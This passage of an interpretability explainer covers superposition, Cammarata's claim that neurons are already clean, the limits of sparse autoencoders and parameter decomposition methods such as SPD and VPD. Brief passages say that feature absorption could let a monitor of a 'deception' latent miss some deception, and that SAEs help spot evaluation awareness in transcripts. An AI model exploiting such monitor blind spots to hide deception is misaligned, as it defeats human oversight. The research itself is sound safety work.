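Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition, but Wes Gurnee and colleagues offered more direct evidence in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). They searched the early layers of open language models for neurons that detect two-word phrases such as "social security". Individual neurons that responded to a phrase also responded to many other things, but a small group of them together detected it well. We would expect this if many phrases share a limited set of neurons.

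In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder, the field's main attempt at undoing superposition, on a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. This produced a dictionary of more than 4,000 elements, many of which they could interpret. By contrast, the median neuron scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

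The dictionary's size alone is weak evidence of superposition, because researchers choose how many elements it has. Those elements also do not have to be separate features. The ten latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count lie in a six-dimensional space, which would suggest superposition if each were a separate feature, but they all describe one curve. A sparse dictionary may therefore be a convenient description of a network that does not use those elements in its computation.

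We also can't tell from the toy model whether the superposition hypothesis is true or merely useful, because Elhage and colleagues assumed that the world consists of many separate, sparse features and then showed what a network does with them. Real concepts come in families, and a network might save space by grouping related concepts instead of packing unrelated ones together.

### Cammarata's rereading of the cat-and-car neuron

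That alternative got little attention until 15 October 2026, when Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main examples. He proposes, as a working hypothesis, that a network's neurons are mostly understandable units and that researchers can study them without first breaking them into other units.

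His best-known example is InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron, which Olah and colleagues had presented as polysemantic. Cammarata now says that it detects a V shape, found in both a pointed cat's face and a car seen at an angle. This description also makes predictions about images that contain neither. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to V-shaped flames, and round shapes push its activation the other way. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* notes that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

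A second example from *Zoom In*, which mattered more for the theory, was a car detector whose output seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata and Olah took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He says this was the only such circuit he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example.

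He attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron branches out from one meaning into neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its meanings unrelated. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes another case from the essay, a neuron in a frontier language model that fired on "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found more "pr" words.

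The strongest experiment is on InceptionV1 itself, whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, kept the size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If neurons mixed unrelated things because the network lacked space, the smallest versions should have mixed them the most. He reports that their neurons instead covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. This is evidence against superposition as the main cause of the uninterpretable neurons in InceptionV1. However, it concerns only one family of image networks, and the original architecture still produces deep layers that are hard to interpret when he retrains it.

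### How clean are a language model's neurons?

For language models, Cammarata's evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. In models of this type, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts these two poles separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that 7% have two related jobs, and that 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A neuron can have a different job at each pole, so the estimate does not mean that 90% of neurons have one job, although people have repeated it that way. Cammarata gives the number because early readers wanted a rough figure, and he warns that it depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one counts as a single thing.

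The 90% is also not comparable to the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's team at OpenAI could interpret in 2023. thezvi objects that the two figures measure different things, and the models also differ. A better comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 study. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using modern AI tools, now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. Because the model is the same, the whole increase must come from better tools and a different standard for what counts as understood, but the two samples don't show how much each contributed.

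In a technical companion published on 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its neurons on any token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those selectively used parts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The team then traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into distinct roles, or "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one far more important than the rest. The team concedes that some neurons are polysemantic.

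The researchers also tested whether short written descriptions predict what neurons do. Given only a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since even a vague description like "something about sport" would separate tennis reports from most other writing. In a harder simulation test, they removed a neuron and put back the activations that the description predicted, token by token. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage from the removal that such a replacement could have repaired.

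Shone and Dunlap examined how neurons affect a model's output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron promotes the word "John" both in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel, so it has the same effect on inputs that look unrelated. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is evidence that many neurons have effects that are simpler than the range of inputs that activate them. However, this interpretation counts "John" as one concept, and a researcher who wants to know whether the model is representing hackers or apostles would need to count it as two.

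Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, made a similar complaint about the original essay. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks its definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. According to Hindustan Times, he also told reporters that understanding part of what each neuron does would not guarantee a complete picture, because a harmless neuron might combine with another to contribute to a dangerous plan. The forum writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but recalls that researchers originally wanted to explain and anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Descriptions that fit a neuron's strong activations on ordinary text may not hold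 in those situations.

Even if neurons were legible, the residual stream would still be in superposition. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which all write to a stream with 1,600 dimensions. If 70% of them each have a main meaning of their own, the stream has to carry many more meanings than it has dimensions. Some features would also not fit in one neuron. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* calls the evidence for curved structures in activations undeniable, and a neuron that responds to one stretch of a curve may be easy to describe without revealing the curve.

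### What would decide between the two views

The dispute is mainly about why several meanings share a neuron. Under superposition, which features share a neuron is almost arbitrary, except that features that often occur together tend to be separated. Under recursive generalization, features share a neuron because they are similar. Researchers could test this by training the same network many times from different random weights, matching neurons across runs by their main meaning, and comparing their secondary meanings. If cars share a neuron with cat faces in run after run, something about the images explains the pairing. Superposition is the better explanation if the second meaning changes from run to run, for example from a cat to a violin to a staircase.

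Such a test needs a control, because people and models often find a common theme when they look for one. The person or model describing the neurons should also receive sets that mix examples from two unrelated neurons, without being told which sets are mixed. If the describer finds "one main job" in many of those sets too, the 90% figure reflects the describer's tendency to find themes more than the behavior of Qwen3-32B's neurons.

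Superposition also predicts specific errors that recursive generalization does not. In the pentagon, activating features 1 and 3 together produces a false reading of feature 2. In a real network, researchers could activate two features that almost never occur together and check whether errors appear in unrelated features whose directions overlap with both. InceptionV1 would be a sensible place to start, since Cammarata has already retrained it at many sizes and it has few enough neurons to compare one by one.

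## Sparse autoencoders and what they leave out

If a layer's activations are sums of a few overlapping feature directions, we could rewrite each activation as a short list of features if we knew the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to learn these directions from the activations alone, without anyone naming concepts in advance. We would still need to find these directions even if neurons were interpretable, because the residual stream would still be in superposition.

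### How an SAE works

Researchers run the model on a large body of text and record its activation vectors at one place, often the residual stream after a certain layer. For each vector x, which has n numbers, the SAE computes

f = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which turns x into a longer list f of m activations, one for each latent in the dictionary. ReLU sets negative results to 0, so the bias b_enc works as a threshold, and a latent stays off unless x points far enough in its encoder direction. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each latent's decoder direction, a column of W_dec, by the latent's activation, then adds the results and a constant vector b_dec to get the reconstruction x̂.

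Training looks for the weights that minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σᵢ fᵢ

The squared error penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The sum of the activations is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and having fewer active latents. Researchers would rather penalise the number of active latents directly, but that number changes in whole steps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. They also fix the length of every decoder direction at 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

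The L1 penalty used to make activations sparse also pulls them below their proper values. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with TopK, which keeps the k largest activations for each token, sets the rest to 0 and trains on the squared error alone. Two less rigid variants are BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent.

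Transcoders and crosscoders differ from SAEs in which activations they take as input and which they reconstruct. Sharkey and colleagues describe a transcoder as using the activations at one layer to reconstruct those of the next, for example an MLP's output from its input. Its latents therefore approximate a step of computation, whereas an SAE's latents represent the activations at one point. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) argues that transcoders are also easier to interpret. A crosscoder can reconstruct many layers at once, so a feature that persists through ten layers can be one latent instead of ten, but this makes it harder to tell what each layer does.

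### The part that the dictionary fails to rebuild

To test whether a reconstruction x̂ keeps the information that later layers use, researchers replace the original activations with x̂ and run those layers. They then measure the rise in cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, using the residual stream five sixths of the way through GPT-4. With the reconstruction in place at that one layer, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Yet the same SAE scored 98.2% on a common measure of quality,

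(CE_zero − CE_recon) / (CE_zero − CE_clean),

where CE_clean is the cross-entropy of the untouched model, CE_recon the value with the reconstruction and CE_zero the value when researchers set the whole vector to 0. Gao and colleagues point out that zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction looks good beside it. If zeroing raised the cross-entropy by 10, a score of 98.2% would still leave a loss of 0.18, which is large for a language model. Papers still report this score, among them *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

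The more recent *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the rise in loss itself for nine open models, from 0.080 for Gemma-2-9B to 0.238 for Pythia-6.9B. This means the models give the right token about 8% to 21% less probability, taking a geometric average. One cause is that a few activations are far larger than the rest. When the researchers let the single direction of greatest variation bypass the SAE and restored it afterwards, the rise shrank by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by no more than 11% in any other model. Converting these figures into a share of training compute requires knowing how each model's loss falls with compute, so they can't show how much SAEs have improved since the GPT-4 result.

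Some of what an SAE misses is structure that can be predicted linearly from the activation, so the error matters more than random noise would. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map from the activation x to the error x − x̂ on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE, and they put the overall figure at about half. A linear probe predicted the size of the error even better. They also found that large SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens as small ones.

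Adding the linear prediction back would lower the error without explaining anything, because the prediction is a dense vector with no latents to interpret. The rest of the error may be harder to remove. In the middle layers that the team studied most closely, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed level of sparsity. New SAEs that the team trained on this remainder reconstructed it badly, and their latents were harder to interpret. The remainder also harmed the model's predictions in proportion to its size. Results from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI are compatible with an error that larger dictionaries don't eliminate, because their curves relating error to dictionary size fitted much better if they levelled off above zero.

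### Why a "starts with S" latent misses "short"

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations perfectly and still have misleading latents. When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, a broad latent often splits into several narrower ones. For example, a latent for mathematics may become one for algebra and one for geometry. Researchers call this feature splitting and disagree on whether it is a fault, since the narrow latents may together serve the same function as the broad one.

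Absorption is a more serious problem because it leaves gaps that are hard to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied how Gemma 2 2B represents the first letter of a word, where the right answer is always known. In one SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which counts both false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.81. But it did not activate on the token "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe on the same activations detected the S.

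Another latent, 1085, was active on "short" and its variants. Its direction aligned with the probe's "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as well as latent 6510's did, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of that direction to the residual stream. Deleting its contribution sharply reduced the model's preference for the answer "S". When the team first removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, deleting the rest had no significant effect, so the "short" latent had absorbed the information that the word starts with S.

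The training objective explains why. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions s and h of length 1, and the activation for "short" is s + h. With one latent for each direction, both are active at 1 and the penalty is 2λ. A single latent with direction (s + h)/√2 can also reconstruct s + h exactly by being active at √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The general "starts with S" latent must then stay off for "short", since it would otherwise add s a second time, but it still activates for words such as "sun". TopK creates the same incentive, because using one latent instead of two leaves room for another that can reduce the error elsewhere.

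Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy experiment with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. When one feature could occur only together with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the more specific feature was present. The features were perfectly sparse and linear in both cases, so absorption requires only concepts that imply other concepts, as most human concepts do, and can occur without superposition or a strange representation.

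The team found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection. Absorption was worse in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably understates the problem, since it counts only cases in which the main latents are inactive and one other latent clearly takes over their role. Someone monitoring a "deception" latent could therefore miss the kinds of deception that have their own latents.

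### Composition, and the search for the right size

The same pressure can merge concepts that do not imply each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE can represent these with six latents, two of which activate for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. It describes each input with fewer active latents, but no longer shows that the network treats colour and shape separately.

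Leask and colleagues looked for such effects in eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They first added latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Reconstruction improved when the added latent captured something the smaller dictionary had missed, and got worse when it duplicated what was already there. Latents whose directions were unlike any in the smaller dictionary usually improved reconstruction. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

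"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" describes training a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions of a large one, to see whether those directions were sums of simpler parts. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Many of the parts also resembled latents in a smaller ordinary SAE. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the large SAE's latent directions.

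Small dictionaries miss information, and large ones contain latents that combine simpler ones. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size yields a canonical set of latents, one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. They tested two language models and no dictionaries as large as OpenAI's, and they leave open whether another method could find canonical units.

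### What larger dictionaries cost, and where they lead

An obvious way to reduce reconstruction error is to make the dictionary larger. Leask and colleagues' comparison of GPT-2 SAEs shows how much this helps when the number of active latents changes little.

| Latents | Active per token | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 44 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42 | 1.21 |
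| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 |

A dictionary 128 times as large cuts the error by 58%, and the last doubling contributes very little. Each doubling also takes more compute than the one before. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of training tokens an SAE needs grows roughly as m^0.65, where m is the number of latents. Compute per token grows about in proportion to m, so doubling the dictionary roughly triples the compute needed to train it. Some of that compute can be wasted on dead latents, which stop activating altogether. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died in some of OpenAI's experiments, but the team reduced this to 7% in its largest SAE.

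Each SAE describes only one place in the network. An SAE with 24,576 latents for GPT-2 small has about 38 million weights, while the layer it describes has about 7 million. Twelve of them, one per layer, would have some 450 million weights, compared with 124 million in the whole model, and they would still skip the places inside each layer. When Sharkey and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of no public attempt to cover every vector space in a model. The problem grows with model size, because larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. However, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* reports decoders with 10 or even 73 times fewer learned values than usual, with some loss of accuracy.

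Unlimited compute would not solve the problem either. A dictionary could then have one latent for every activation vector in the data. Each vector would need only one active latent and the error would be zero, the best possible result for both accuracy and sparsity. But the dictionary would just be a copy of the data and would not show what different inputs have in common. An SAE that does better on its training objective is therefore not always a better explanation, and researchers have to judge at what size a dictionary stops being useful.

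### Different seeds, different latents

An SAE's starting weights are random, and a different seed can produce a different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched the latents one to one and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match, where 1 means identical directions. For an MLP in Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 latents per SAE, 42% were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents per SAE, 30% were shared. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia MLP, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

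Some of the unmatched latents were meaningful. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description proved accurate in an automatic test. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. So a single training run misses concepts that another would have found. SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Longer training also increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, so similarities between its dictionaries for neighbouring layers may partly come from their common starting point.

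A much larger experiment suggests that the disagreement matters less than these percentages imply. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few latents were near the average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing unstable latents damaged the model's predictions far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings more than three times as often as those of stable latents, which more often stood for phrases and broader meanings.

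The unstable latents of different runs also covered much the same region of activation space, though their individual directions differed. On the weekday circle, for example, one SAE might place its latents at Monday, Wednesday and Friday and another at points in between, and both could describe the circle about equally well. In such cases the seed determines an arbitrary choice of axes. But unstable latents are on average active on fewer tokens, and averages over ordinary text can't rule out that one of them represents a rare and important concept.

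What an SAE learns also depends on its training text. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Kissane and co-authors in which SAEs trained on ordinary web-style text generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats had them. More training text does not necessarily lead SAEs to learn the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that an SAE's "functional behavior does not guarantee feature reproducibility".

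### Interpretable latents in a network that has learned nothing

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that when a language model describes the latents of SAEs trained on a transformer's activations, the usual automatic scores do not distinguish a trained transformer from one with random weights. This weakens a common defense of SAEs, which is that people or language models can describe their latents.

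A random transformer still assigns each token its own vector, and its layers pass some of that information along. An SAE can therefore find a latent that is active on the word "river", and the description "the word river" will score well. The latent reflects a regularity in the text rather than anything the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied a similar control to the SAE itself. It froze some parts of SAEs at random values and found that these SAEs came close to fully trained ones on several metrics.

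A high interpretability score is weak evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned unless the same procedure gives clearly lower scores on a network with random weights. Neither control proves that the latents of trained models are illusions, though. Gurnee and colleagues intervened on the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku and confirmed that it affects line breaks, and random weights could not produce that count.

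### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Most of these failures are problems if SAEs are meant to list everything a model represents, but they matter less if the aim is to find new concepts to investigate. A researcher has to name a concept before training a probe for it, whereas an SAE produces thousands of candidates. Finding one that is surprising and real is useful even if the SAE missed ten others.

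Anthropic's researchers use SAEs to examine transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly. They look at which latents were active and sometimes find a more general tendency, such as distress or an awareness of being evaluated. They can then check other transcripts for the same latent. *BehaviorBox* (2025) used an SAE to find kinds of text on which one language model does better than another. Its input combined word vectors with the probabilities that the models gave to each word, so nobody had to guess in advance where the models would differ. Sharkey and colleagues also mention a latent that tracked whether sentences were grammatical more accurately than the dataset's official labels. They add that, more often, no small set of latents exists for a useful concept. When the concept is already known, SAEs have not beaten simpler tools on many practical tasks.

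### Repairs tried up to late 2026

Many repairs change the function that decides which latents are active. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) lowered reconstruction error in all eight of its main comparisons while keeping nearly the same number of active latents. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) used sparsemax, which lets the number of active latents vary with the input, and reduced both reconstruction error and the damage to GPT-2 small's predictions. But if an SAE still gets a better score by using one latent instead of two, training still favors absorbing "starts with S" into "short".

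Nested dictionaries change the training objective so that the first few latents must reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. This should discourage absorption, because a "starts with S" latent in the smallest group can't rely on a "short" latent that only a larger group contains. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, earlier work found that the ordering also makes dictionaries more consistent across seeds. To reduce instability, they instead pool the latents of several SAEs, remove near-duplicates and build a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal SAE, but some of its latents drifted back towards unstable directions, which suggests that those directions are useful for reconstruction.

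An ordinary SAE produces too many activations to read. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) addresses this by averaging the residual stream over each conversation turn and giving the SAE that single vector instead of one per token. The training data contained about 1.58 million turns and 266 million tokens, or 168 tokens per turn. With 128 active latents per vector, an average turn yields over 21,000 activations in an ordinary SAE and 128 in the averaged one.

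The averaged latents are also more general. In one example, an AI assistant wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. When the researchers examined this turn with SAEs trained on activations of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the strongest ordinary latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged latent was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. Anthropic had another model judge the two kinds, and it rated the averaged latents the better full description of a turn 77% of the time. However, it could use them to pick the right turn out of ten in only 74% of cases, against 95% for ordinary latents, which often preserve particular words. The loss function is the usual one, so absorption remains possible with averaged latents too. A latent for wrong answers to number puzzles might keep a broader latent for mistakes from activating on those turns.

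## Decomposing weights instead of activations, and training models that are easier to take apart

Even an SAE that missed nothing would describe only a network's activations, the numbers that pass through it. Sharkey and colleagues argue that the network's mechanisms are its weights together with fixed operations such as ReLU, and that activations only interact with these mechanisms. An SAE might show that a latent for France is active before a certain layer and a latent for Paris after it, but we would still have to find out how the layer gets from one to the other. Transcoders come closer to showing this, but they use new weights in a wider network, so they may reach the same output by a different method.

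A mechanism is a part of the weights that carries out one step of the computation. The simplest kind is a rank-one matrix, uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors. It turns an activation vector x into (v·x)u, so it measures how far x points along v and writes that amount along u. For example, if v is a direction for France and u is a direction for Paris, the matrix turns a mention of France into evidence for Paris. On text unrelated to France, v·x is close to zero, so the matrix has almost no effect.

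A layer's weights may be the sum of thousands of such matrices, and researchers can see only the total. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits series, explains that researchers would like to read weights directly because a weight describes one unit's effect on another in every context, whereas an activation belongs to a single input. But a single weight between two polysemantic neurons mixes many effects.

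### Three conditions on the parts

Parameter decomposition tries to recover the parts from the total. Since any total can be split in infinitely many ways, the method imposes three conditions:

- The components add up to the network's original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Each component is as simple as possible, ideally a low-rank matrix in one or a few layers.

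The second condition assumes that networks use different mechanisms on different inputs. If every input needed all the weights equally, there would be nothing to separate.

Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues published the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the k highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the original output. According to Apollo Research, where the team worked, APD largely succeeded on three toy networks. In the toy model of superposition, it found the weights that belong to each feature. In the other two, it separated computations that each involved several neurons. But it needed a lot of tuning, and some components still mixed mechanisms. The team suspected that the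 fixed k caused this mixing, because if k is 1 and an input needs two mechanisms, both have to go into the same component.

APD also takes too much memory and compute for real models, because each component has as many parameters as the whole network. For GPT-2 small, 1,000 components would have 124 billion parameters in total.

### Varying the parts that the network does not need

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed both the fixed k and the full-size components. Their method, SPD, works as follows:

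1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, W ≈ Σ u_c·v_cᵀ, called subcomponents. There can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms in superposition.
2. For each input, small additional networks predict a number g_c between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent. This is its causal importance, where 1 means that the network can't do without it.
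3. SPD multiplies each subcomponent by m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)·r_c, where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 keeps its full strength, while one with importance 0 can end up anywhere between absent and full strength.
4. It runs the network with these altered weights. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the predicted importances to keep the output close to the original, while a penalty, Σ|g_c|^p, pushes the importances towards 0.

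The random strengths rule out a false solution that resembles feature splitting in SAEs. Suppose a layer copies a point on the weekday circle. Two rank-one matrices, one per coordinate, can do this for every day. Another decomposition could have seven matrices, d·dᵀ for each day's direction d, with only the current day's matrix marked as important. It would copy every day correctly with one matrix instead of two. But SPD also turns on the unimportant matrices at random strengths. If Tuesday's matrix is fully on when the day is Monday, it adds a vector of length 0.62 in Tuesday's direction and moves the answer away from Monday. With all seven fully on, the result is 3.5 times as long as it should be. An extra component could correct the total, but SPD would vary its strength too, so the copy would still be wrong.

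SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy models and in two harder ones that APD struggled with. However, each subcomponent has rank one and belongs to a single matrix, so researchers still have to group subcomponents into larger mechanisms. In the toy models, they already knew the right groups.

### A language model with 67 million weights

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended SPD to a toy transformer that continues repeated sequences and to part of GPT-2 small. The first decomposition of a full language model came from Goodfire, where Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey had moved. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and applied it to a four-layer transformer they had trained themselves. They left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, and split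 the other 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, with 205 needed for an average token.

VPD makes two main changes to SPD. First, as well as using random strengths, it uses an optimiser to search for the strengths that do the most damage. This is a stricter test, because random sampling rarely finds the worst combination. Second, its penalty on each subcomponent grows slightly faster than in proportion to how often the subcomponent is used, so one subcomponent needed on half of all tokens is penalised more than two combined that are each needed on a quarter. This makes training more likely to separate unrelated mechanisms that happen to fit into one rank-one matrix.

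The table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents switched on. The last column shows what fraction of the original training run it took to reach the same loss.

| Weights in use | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

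For comparison, OpenAI's largest SAE for GPT-4 scored 10% on this measure while replacing activations at only one layer. VPD's 12% covers nearly the whole network, but the network is tiny, and the measure also depends on how efficiently each model was trained. The "unneeded" subcomponents still contribute something, since predictions improve when they are partly on (last two rows). This may be partly because training set them to random and adversarial strengths but never turned them all off completely.

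VPD damaged predictions less than transcoders trained in the usual way, for the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained and tested the methods on matching objectives, although VPD did better when the test objective differed from the training one. They also had a language model spot the odd one out among texts that otherwise activated the same part. VPD's subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder latents on this test if the team ignored importances below 0.1.

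The clearest gain is in attention, which has been hard to decompose with SAEs and transcoders. An attention head computes its score by multiplying two vectors, the query and the key. Decomposing the weights that produce these vectors turns the score into a sum over pairs of subcomponents, one from each side. In the model's second attention layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair that makes positions attend to the tokens just before them. The pair's weights span several heads. Removing its query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query subcomponents had little effect.

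The team also edited the model by hand. One subcomponent was needed almost only on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley. They replaced its u with a direction that promotes the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects than the hand edit. With only ten examples, fine-tuning did better than the edit near the emoticons but worse on the rest of the data. The team chose this task partly because the model had a few subcomponents dedicated to it. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, an informal hackathon project on the same model, trained only selected subcomponents, and results improved when its author trained only the one whose description mentioned only German. Both experiments suggest that subcomponents can be useful targets for changing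 a model's behavior, but neither shows that edits would work as well where many mechanisms interact.

### What still fails

Subcomponents that VPD marks as unimportant can still change the model's output greatly when a search looks for harmful ways to vary them together. Bushnaq and colleagues varied only these subcomponents and measured how far the output moved from the original, using a divergence that is 0 for identical predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the altered model's predictions were further from the original's than uniform guesses would be.

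Perfect robustness may be the wrong goal, though. In superposition, every inactive mechanism adds a little noise. If 1,000 of them each contribute 0.01 or −0.01 at random, the contributions mostly cancel, typically leaving noise of about 0.3. An adversary that removes only the negative contributions can raise it to about 5, even though the network wasn't using any of these mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues reduce this problem in their tests by making the adversary use the same strengths across a batch of texts, but they can't say how much robustness is enough. This matters because they want to combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model, which works only if switching on the parts needed for one input doesn't disrupt another.

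Choosing the number of subcomponents is less of a problem than choosing the dictionary size is for SAEs. When the team varied the available number eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a somewhat stricter count, whereas transcoders used nearly every latent they were given. However, the penalty on importance and two learning rates usually need extensive tuning for each new model. If the penalty is too high, the decomposition collapses, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents stay active.

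The compute required also remains a barrier. Decomposing the model took about 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter of the number used to train it, but each token required several runs of the model. The evidence so far comes from a model about half the size of GPT-2 small, though a forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about".

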